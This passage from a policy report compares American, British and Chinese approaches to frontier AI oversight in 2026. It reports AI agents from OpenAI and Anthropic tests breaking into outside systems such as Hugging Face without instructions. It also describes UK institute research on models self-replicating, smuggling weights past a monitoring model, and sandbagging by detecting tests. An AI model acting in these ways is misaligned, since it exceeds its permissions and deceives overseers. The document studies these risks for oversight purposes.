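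The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was meanwhile investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

### The Accord's four layers

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products at a conference that day. Technology executives had warned before the meeting that the industry should slow frontier development or risk losing control, as Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reported, but the signatories did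 not promise to slow down.

They promised four layers of controls and audits:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
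- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Large companies already organise their financial reporting in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. They have these layers because people who run a system have motives to overlook its faults, so somebody further away should check their work. The model is sensible, and it gives directors less excuse for not knowing about a problem.

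Financial audits, however, rest on common accounting standards, a public body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and legal penalties for false reports. The Accord has none of these. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test. AI auditing is also much newer than financial auditing. An accountant can compare the books with a bank statement, but an AI auditor has no equally reliable record of what a model will do in an untested situation.

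The Accord is legally a voluntary promise, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories wrote that it may make sense, over time, to turn its steps into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the most prominent signatory to have called for slower development, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". But Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, according to Basu.

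The table compares the Accord with the June order.

| | Order of 2 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems without permission |
| Who examines the model | Government agencies | The company, then an auditor it chooses |
| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it | During training and deployment |
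| Public standard | None, since the benchmark is classified | None yet, though the companies agreed to develop one |
| Who can stop a release | The company | The company |

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord contains no threshold and no promise to halt. But it adds outside auditors, whereas the Seoul companies had mostly judged themselves and the White House had no way to check the 2023 promises.

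Officials and the companies set deadlines when they met on 3 December. Each company agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold the first meeting of each board committee on compliance by the same date. These deadlines make the Accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises, because outsiders can ask on 1 January 2027 who the auditors are, though the quality of the audits will take longer to assess.

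### A new name for the same systems

A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed Order 14434 (91 Fed. Reg. 63129, published 2 October). It tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows and not to "acknowledge" the old terms. It exempts existing regulations, contracts and other documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the full text.

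Trump argued that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology because it suggests a machine that imitates people, while today's systems increasingly add to human ingenuity in science, medicine and most other fields. The order does not mention risk, safety or security. At the launch that morning of America.gov, a federal website that runs on models from Google and xAI, he said "it's not artificial. It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk.

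Researchers, and Sunak in 2023, had used "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as the stage after artificial general intelligence, which would match people in every area. The word mattered to people worried about catastrophe because humans might be unable to control such a system.

The new official term, "super intelligence", keeps the old statutory definition for now. Mondaq summarises that definition, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Spam filters and film recommendation software both meet it. Federal officials must therefore describe a spam filter as super intelligence, even though it outperforms people only at sorting mail.

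The phrase "human-defined objectives" also reflects the product view, in which people set the goal and the machine works towards it. The definition covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because people gave them a test to pass, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that a system might come to pursue other goals.

The change makes the public debate harder to follow. Less than a week earlier, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their bills to ban superintelligence, which in the government's new vocabulary sounds like a proposal to ban all AI. There is no proof that Trump intended this confusion, and he had begun promoting the term before they introduced the bills. Hindustan Times suggested instead that the White House wanted to improve the technology's image. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for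 AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that was the aim, the term was an odd choice, because people who already want more guardrails may not be reassured to hear AI called super intelligent.

Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed statutory definition that "reflects the capabilities" he had praised. A court would struggle to apply a definition that depended on whether a program unlocks new forms of creativity. A definition restricted to the most capable systems would be easier to justify, but laws that now refer to artificial intelligence might then stop covering ordinary software. Arnold & Porter noted that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under existing laws, and that Trump had not said whether the proposal would become public.

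Only Congress can adopt it. The Democrats won majorities in both houses on 3 November, so from January Trump will need some of their votes. Those majorities will also decide whether any part of the Accord becomes law.

Trump has claimed more power over the word than his order gives him. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November, annoyed with a Fox News presenter, he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* observed that he did not explain who would have to use it, or how. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so a rule might cover prospectuses and annual reports but would be unlikely to cover news broadcasts.

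The old frontier-risk language still appears in those documents. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported from Reuters. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, including remote ones, so this warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. It is still a stronger warning than anything in the order or the Accord.

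### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after his meeting with the companies, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Clayton leads it. The other leading members are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public-interest groups and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

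The Force has two jobs that may conflict. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. A day earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the group would spend 120 days assessing AI's risks and opportunities and then recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). Counted from that report, the 120 days end on 31 January 2027, which is also the companies' deadline for putting their minimum standards in place. If the Force recommends more federal oversight, it will do so before anyone can know whether the Accord works.

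Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would write safety and security standards for the industry. Clayton knows this model well because he chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, and the SEC supervises a similar organisation for American stockbrokers. That organisation makes rules for its members and fines those who break them, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Without a supervisor and compulsory membership, an AI equivalent would be closer to a trade association.

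In November, Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, until the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies. He still runs national intelligence and the group that will advise on overseeing AI. The NSA must consult the head of the cyber office, among others, about covered frontier models.

### Frontier risk or national security?

One reading of 2026 is that Trump's government came back to the concerns it had dismissed. PPC Land called the June order "a full circle, completed in 17 months", counting from the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Decent evidence supports this reading. Officials again single out the most capable models and want to see them before release. Trump signed the Accord, which discusses monitoring models during training for "alignment", a term from the research on loss of control. He also asked for advice on federal oversight, after a year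 of telling agencies and states to regulate less.

The comparison with Biden is imprecise, though. Trump's June framework goes further by offering access to the model itself, not just to a company's test results. But it is otherwise more limited, because companies may decline and officials examine only cyber capabilities. Testing also continued in between, as CAISI's work in 2025 shows.

On the other reading, the government added a security measure to a policy that was still about growth. The order begins by rejecting burdensome regulation. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House called Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and listed the removal of Biden's AI policies among his achievements. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a summary for business, even described the order's goal as promoting innovation and reducing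 burdensome regulation. That description closely follows the order's opening but is hard to reconcile with the order's main new mechanism. At the United Nations, Kratsios argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

The second reading explains the June order better. The order addresses hostile hacking, gives the lead to agencies that defend computer systems, and calls for faster repairs and more prosecutions. The Accord is harder to classify. After the summer's incidents, its signatories had to address models that break in without instructions, which is part of the frontier-risk problem, but they chose self-regulation, a remedy from the innovation frame. At the White House, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned," reconciling the two frames much as Sunak had in 2023, by presenting safety as good for business.

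Voluntary access may work fairly well for cyber capability alone. A developer gains if its customers' systems are repaired before criminals get a similar model, and the NSA knows things about hostile states that a company does not. Voluntary access is less suited to a model that acts on its own. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure happened while the companies were running their own tests, so a government review shortly before release could come too late to prevent one. The Accord's monitoring covers that earlier period, but the company does it itself, and OpenAI took a week to work out that the attackers were its own agents.

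## Did Britain's institute change with its name?

British officials were testing unreleased AI models by February 2024, more than two years before Trump signed his June order. The organisation that does this work has had four names. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the government announced it in April 2023, first calling it the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit ended, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February 2025.

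Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Several reporters wrote that Britain had dropped AI safety. The institute published enough plans and results before and after the renaming for readers to check both claims.

### The plan of 2023

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its testers would look at four things:

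- what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as help with hacking, disinformation or weapons;
- its effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation;
- how well its safeguards and security stand up to attack;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The institute would not be a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a release, so its influence would depend on companies and ministers acting on its findings.

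Officials also defined "AI safety" as preventing almost any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack and theft. Under those definitions, stopping a terrorist from using a chatbot to make a weapon is safety work, and an AI Security Institute would mostly protect models from hackers. Kyle used "security" in its everyday political sense of protecting the country from enemies and criminals, so much of what he called security in 2025 had counted as safety in 2023.

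### The announcement in Munich

Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes an institute concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

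The press release contained mixed messages about how much was changing. In it, Kyle promised continuity, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". But the government's press officers also called the institute "revitalised" and the day's news a "reset".

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific discovery. A new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, made the agreement. Meyer (2025) noted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the agreement was not exclusive and that nobody mentioned money. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would also keep working with the institute. A government can sensibly buy from a company whose products it tests, as it does with medicines, but the agreement gave ministers a reason to hope that Anthropic's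 models would do well.

Meyer wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to be working on AI "running amok". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the name change to the refusal in Paris and described Britain as turning to innovation without the burden of regulation. Both readings had some basis, because the Munich press release does not mention loss of control.

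Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) cited Yoshua Bengio's safety report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said Britain should not ignore that possibility. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) repeated the passage and said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In Munich, he had talked to a conference of generals and diplomats only about the risks from hostile people, so anyone who relied on that speech would have misunderstood his policy.

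### Loss of control stayed

The institute's researchers were blunter than the minister. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists autonomous systems as one of six risk areas and warns that models may increasingly be able to "autonomously cause catastrophic harms".

The researchers had built 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them the model has to smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a second model that is watching it. They also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They described three ways a model could do this:

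- it misbehaves so rarely that a small number of trials would miss it;
- it waits for evidence that the date is later than any test before release;
- it recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

In all of these cases, the model can misbehave without anyone asking it to, so the research rests on the agent view of AI, even though Kyle had announced the institute's new name with examples that mostly treat AI as a criminal's tool. The AI Security Institute's alignment team went further, writing in a post on its plans that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

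The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Some models could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when researchers told them to. The researchers had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to self-replicate or sandbag.

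The 60 percent is a success rate on simplified pieces of a longer process, and a model would have to complete many of them in a row to escape. If five steps were independent and each worked 60 percent of the time, all five would work in about 8 percent of attempts (0.6⁵). This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and a model might be able to retry. The trend in the success rate is more informative than its current level, since a model that improves a little at every step improves much faster at the whole sequence.

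The institute also pays other people to work on the problem. It launched the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025 with 15 million pounds, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the time that badly aligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Transformer compared the sum with the roughly 12 million dollars that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on similar technical projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

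By February 2026 the fund had grown to 27 million pounds for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of 450,000 pounds each. The UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* on the last day of the New Delhi summit. Even in this announcement, ministers presented the research mainly as a way to get people to use AI. "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it," said Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The funded researchers are trying to keep powerful systems under human control, which would be worth doing even if it had no effect on public trust.

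The government promised a second round of grants for that summer. But according to the website of the AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. OpenAI supplied 5.6 million pounds, about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. This is a reasonable way to pay for research the companies need, but some of them also depend on the institute for an independent opinion of their models.

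### Bias went, and other social research grew

Before the renaming, social effects were a main part of the institute's plans. A government page on the AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations listed them as one of three key risks, alongside misuse and autonomous systems. The institute had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the research. According to Meyer, it had also invited grant applications on whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases when used in transport or the emergency services.

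The table compares the plan of November 2023 with the agenda of May 2025 and the work that followed.

| Subject | Plan of 2023 | Agenda of 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Included | More than 80 automated tests | Tests of new models in 2026 |
| Chemistry and biology | Included | Included, details withheld | Comparison of models with human experts |
| Crime | Cybercrime only | Separate area, with the Home Office | Tests of whether models help with crimes |
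| Loss of control | Included | Included | Self-replication tests, Alignment Project |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Included | Large study published in *Science* |
| Jobs, overreliance, failures in critical services | Not listed | New for 2025 | Monitoring of how people use AI |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not among the six risk areas | Left to other parts of DSIT |

Meyer was therefore wrong about societal risks in general. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the study of persuasion had more than 76,000 participants. The institute also found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company. Its Societal Resilience Team looks for dangers such as many AI agents together destabilising a market, or operators of essential services trusting wrong answers from AI. The AI Security Institute says the team's task includes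 proposing policies to the government as well as assessing risks.

The institute did drop bias, so Kyle was wrong to claim continuity on that point. It is harder to establish how much practical work ended, because the 2023 paper only states an intention to test for bias, which is weak evidence that anyone had got far with it. Freedom of speech was not one of the four areas in 2023, so Kyle was renouncing something the institute had never planned to do. Meyer thought the new mission was part of a strategy to align with Trump. Kyle's wording would have pleased an American administration that regarded efforts against bias and misinformation as censorship, but he never gave that as his reason. He told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

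In the institute's new work on criminal misuse, officials write questions that ask for technical help with a crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reword each question many times, put all the versions to several models, and use another model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A high share of substantial answers means that the developer has not trained the model well to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the tests cover only text, allow only one attempt, and measure whether a model complies, not whether its advice would work. In February the government gave child sexual abuse images as its main example of the new team's work, but by May the institute described that subject as an "emerging area" it was exploring.

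Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote at the end of 2025 that it had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit". I think that describes the change better than Kyle or his critics did. The institute dropped one subject, added crime and the wider economic effects of AI, and continued nearly all its other work.

### Money, staff and tests

Ministers kept building up the institute after renaming it, which suggests the government had not lost interest in AI safety. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now claims to have recruited more than 100 technical staff, though that figure may include people who have left. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed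 AI body in the world.

Hogarth chaired the organisation when it was a taskforce and under both later names. Jade Leung, who helped build the research programme, remained chief technology officer until she became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The taskforce began with 100 million pounds in 2023. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that the institute received 240 million pounds in 2025 and has an annual budget of about 66 million. At that rate, the 240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so it presumably covers several years of work. The column puts the budget of the equivalent American body at 10 million dollars a year.

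In October 2026 ministers promised another 120 million pounds, nearly two years' spending at the current rate, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The timing suggests that concern about cyber risk contributed to the decision, though departments usually take months to negotiate budgets.

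In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ranked it among the strongest models it had examined for cyber skills. The institute's earlier Trends Report said that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In a second 2026 evaluation, the institute found that the pace had increased and that recent models had beaten its earlier projections.

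The other evaluation compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, and Kyle had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". If a company restricts access to a closed model as a safeguard, defenders have only about four to seven months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

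Both examples concern hacking, which fits the new name. But the institute also published a report in May 2026 on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

### The critics

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of work on bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told Meyer that harms from bias and discrimination are well established, and that the government seemed to be signalling that it no longer saw them as a priority. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would take on the work.

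In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle replied that DSIT deals with those matters elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing bias, and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. This division is defensible. A specialist in pathogens has little to add on whether a hiring program treats women fairly, and much unfairness arises from the way an employer uses a system. But nothing in Kyle's description suggests that either programme would examine a frontier model before release. The institute has that access, so the officials best placed to find a bias in the underlying model early have stopped looking for it.

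Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the industry, argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She pointed out that such models have their own security weaknesses, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She feared that superficial checks would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted testing "insulated from industry partnerships".

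The announcement only partly supports her reading. Kyle described the laboratory's job as assessing the dangers of advanced AI, not approving AI for the armed forces, and under its founding plan the institute doesn't certify models. Her point about independence is stronger. The institute sees unreleased models because companies let it, its grant programme takes their money, and it calls itself their "independent technical partner". It has published unwelcome findings, including weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But its public summaries mostly report trends without comparing named companies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it treated any of them gently.

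### A bill that hasn't appeared

Kyle presented the renaming as part of a plan for growth. The month before, the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies. He told Parliament that none of this would be possible without managing the risks. Sunak had made the same argument at the Royal Society in 2023, so the government's argument changed less after the 2024 change of party than the institute's new name suggests.

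The parties differed more over legislation. Sunak had refused to rush into regulation, while Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By the autumn of 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to impose it.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has "no statutory power". No regulator can insist on testing a model before release or stop a dangerous one from being released. British law applies mainly once somebody uses a system, so responsibility falls more on the hospital or employer that uses a model than on the company that designed it.

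The committee, whose members came from several parties and both houses, proposed a single regulator and a law covering the whole supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the regulator could impose sanctions. The committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and the development of some very powerful systems, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Its report put discrimination and privacy, which the institute had given up or left to others, back at the centre of the argument, and also covered artificial general intelligence.

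There are serious objections to the plan. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry, since hospitals and law firms use AI very differently. That argument is stronger against a single regulator for all uses than against a power to test frontier models, because only a few companies build them and the institute's staff already know how to examine them.

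Compelling companies to cooperate might also damage the institute's relations with them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A company that shares an early model with friendly researchers may be more guarded with an inspector who can fine it. Yet voluntary cooperation is least reliable when it matters most, because a company with an alarming result has the strongest motive to stop cooperating. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that some of the calls for tighter rules now come from inside the industry, and that a member of Parliament has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's support.

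Ministers were due to answer the committee by 14 November 2026. Their October budget had offered money instead of new powers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises 165 million pounds for a biosecurity programme, help for British chip designers, and 10 million pounds a year to study how AI will change jobs. The chancellor, John Healey, called this a "distinctively British approach". Narayan said the new biosecurity laboratory would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security", so a minister was again using the word "safety", which Kyle had removed from the institute's name.

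### The network changed its name too

At Bletchley, governments had agreed to support a research network on frontier AI. The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to link their new safety institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, while Biden was still president. Its purpose was practical, because if two institutes test the same model in different ways and get different answers, neither government can be confident of its own result. Developers would also like to avoid repeating similar tests for ten countries.

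Within a year the name no longer suited its members, because Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and the American institute had become CAISI. By December 2025 the group had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont said the change reflected a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. The new name was also convenient, because a government can help measure a model's hacking skills without saying whether it regards them as a safety problem, a security problem or a commercial advantage.

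The network's members have kept working under the new name. In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the AI Security Institute published the network's account of what its members agree on in evaluating AI and which questions remain open. Common evaluation methods would make it easier to set the international thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul, but governments would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

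## What do China's AI rules regulate?

China already had three sets of binding AI rules in force when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The rules covered everyday services such as news feeds, face-swapping apps and chatbots, and did not address catastrophic risk. Their main author is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content in China. Its officials have treated AI as another source of content for which a company is responsible. Of the five frames, product-and-content fits these rules best.

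### A new rule for each new service

Chinese officials wrote a separate set of rules whenever a new kind of AI service became popular, rather than beginning with a general AI law.

| Rules on | In force since | Services covered | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | 1 March 2022 | News feeds, search rankings, shopping suggestions | Let users switch off personalised recommendations |
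| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Tools that generate or alter voices, faces and other media | Label content and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Chatbots, image and video generators | Answer for what the service produces |
| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Generators, and the platforms that carry their output | Mark AI content visibly and in the file's data |
| Human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | AI companions and virtual partners | Prevent emotional dependence |

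Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of these rules, shows that some of the early concerns were ordinary. Under the 2022 rules, a shopping app may not use a customer's habits to charge them an unreasonable price. It must also explain the basic logic of its recommendations and offer a version for minors that limits content and time. The deep synthesis rules extended the same approach to AI dubbing and virtual pop idols.

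China's new AI rules add to the earlier ones. A company that offers a talking AI companion must follow the 2022 rules on filing its algorithm, the deep synthesis rules on labels and identity checks, the generative AI rules on training data and complaints, and the newest rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

This method is fast because ministries can issue such rules without waiting for the legislature, and each set deals with a problem officials have already seen. But no one writes a rule for a danger until it appears in a popular service.

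### What the provider of a chatbot must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Under Article 9, a provider bears responsibility as the producer of online content. This makes a chatbot company responsible for its chatbot's answers, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, although nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

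Article 4 requires content to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. These values are too vague to test a chatbot against, but the article also names forbidden content, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and make their services more accurate.

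Training data must come from lawful sources. Providers need consent or another legal ground to use personal information, and must try to make the data more truthful and diverse. They may not collect unnecessary personal information from users or illegally keep records that identify them. They must offer an easy way to complain, publish time limits for replying, and keep minors from becoming addicted to the service. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

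Article 17 also requires providers of any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase refers to services that could influence what many people think or move them to act together. A chatbot open to everyone would normally qualify, while a tool that only draws circuit diagrams probably would not.

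The agencies also wrote that the state gives equal weight to development and security, and they encouraged work on chips, algorithms and shared training data. Sunak tried to combine both aims later that year without binding rules.

### The exemption for research

The 2023 measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train the country's most capable model and keep it for its own staff without the measures requiring an assessment or filing.

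Exempting AI services that are not offered to the public suits a regulator worried about content, because an answer that the public never sees cannot mislead or offend it. The exemption is poorly suited to the fear that a model might act on its own. In Biden's order of October 2023, the trigger was the training run rather than public release. China's generative AI measures would not have covered a Chinese company running the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though criminal law would still have applied.

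The exemption is also narrower in practice than its wording suggests. A company that hopes to launch a product will need records of where its training data came from, so it has to follow the data rules while still doing research. Latham & Watkins reports that Chinese regulators also issued measures on ethical review in March 2026. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must now set up ethics committees, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts.

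### One chatbot, from training to launch

A company in China that wants to offer the public a text chatbot would find the details of the security assessment in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard replaced looser guidance from February 2024, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described as a supporting document for the Article 17 assessment.

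The standard's title contains the word *ānquán*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The British government announced a change of priorities by replacing "safety" with "security", which a Chinese ministry could not do as easily because *ānquán* covers both.

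The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and damage to health;
- two risks for sensitive services such as medical advice, namely badly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

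None of the 31 mentions cyberattacks, deception by the model or loss of control, though non-binding texts such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework do. Instructions for making a weapon could still count as endangering national security.

Before the company collects training text from a website, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the site if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the text, it repeats the check and then filters everything. It must also train the chatbot on a mix of foreign and domestic sources.

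Next the company must write at least 2,000 questions to test what the chatbot produces, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can choose the topics of the remaining 870. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The table lists the main checks.

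| What the testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training text, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Filtered training text, by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

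A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which allows it to decline at most 15 of 300 questions. Those questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, as well as subjects like gender and health. The company therefore needs a chatbot that discusses the political system acceptably, rather than one that refuses all political questions.

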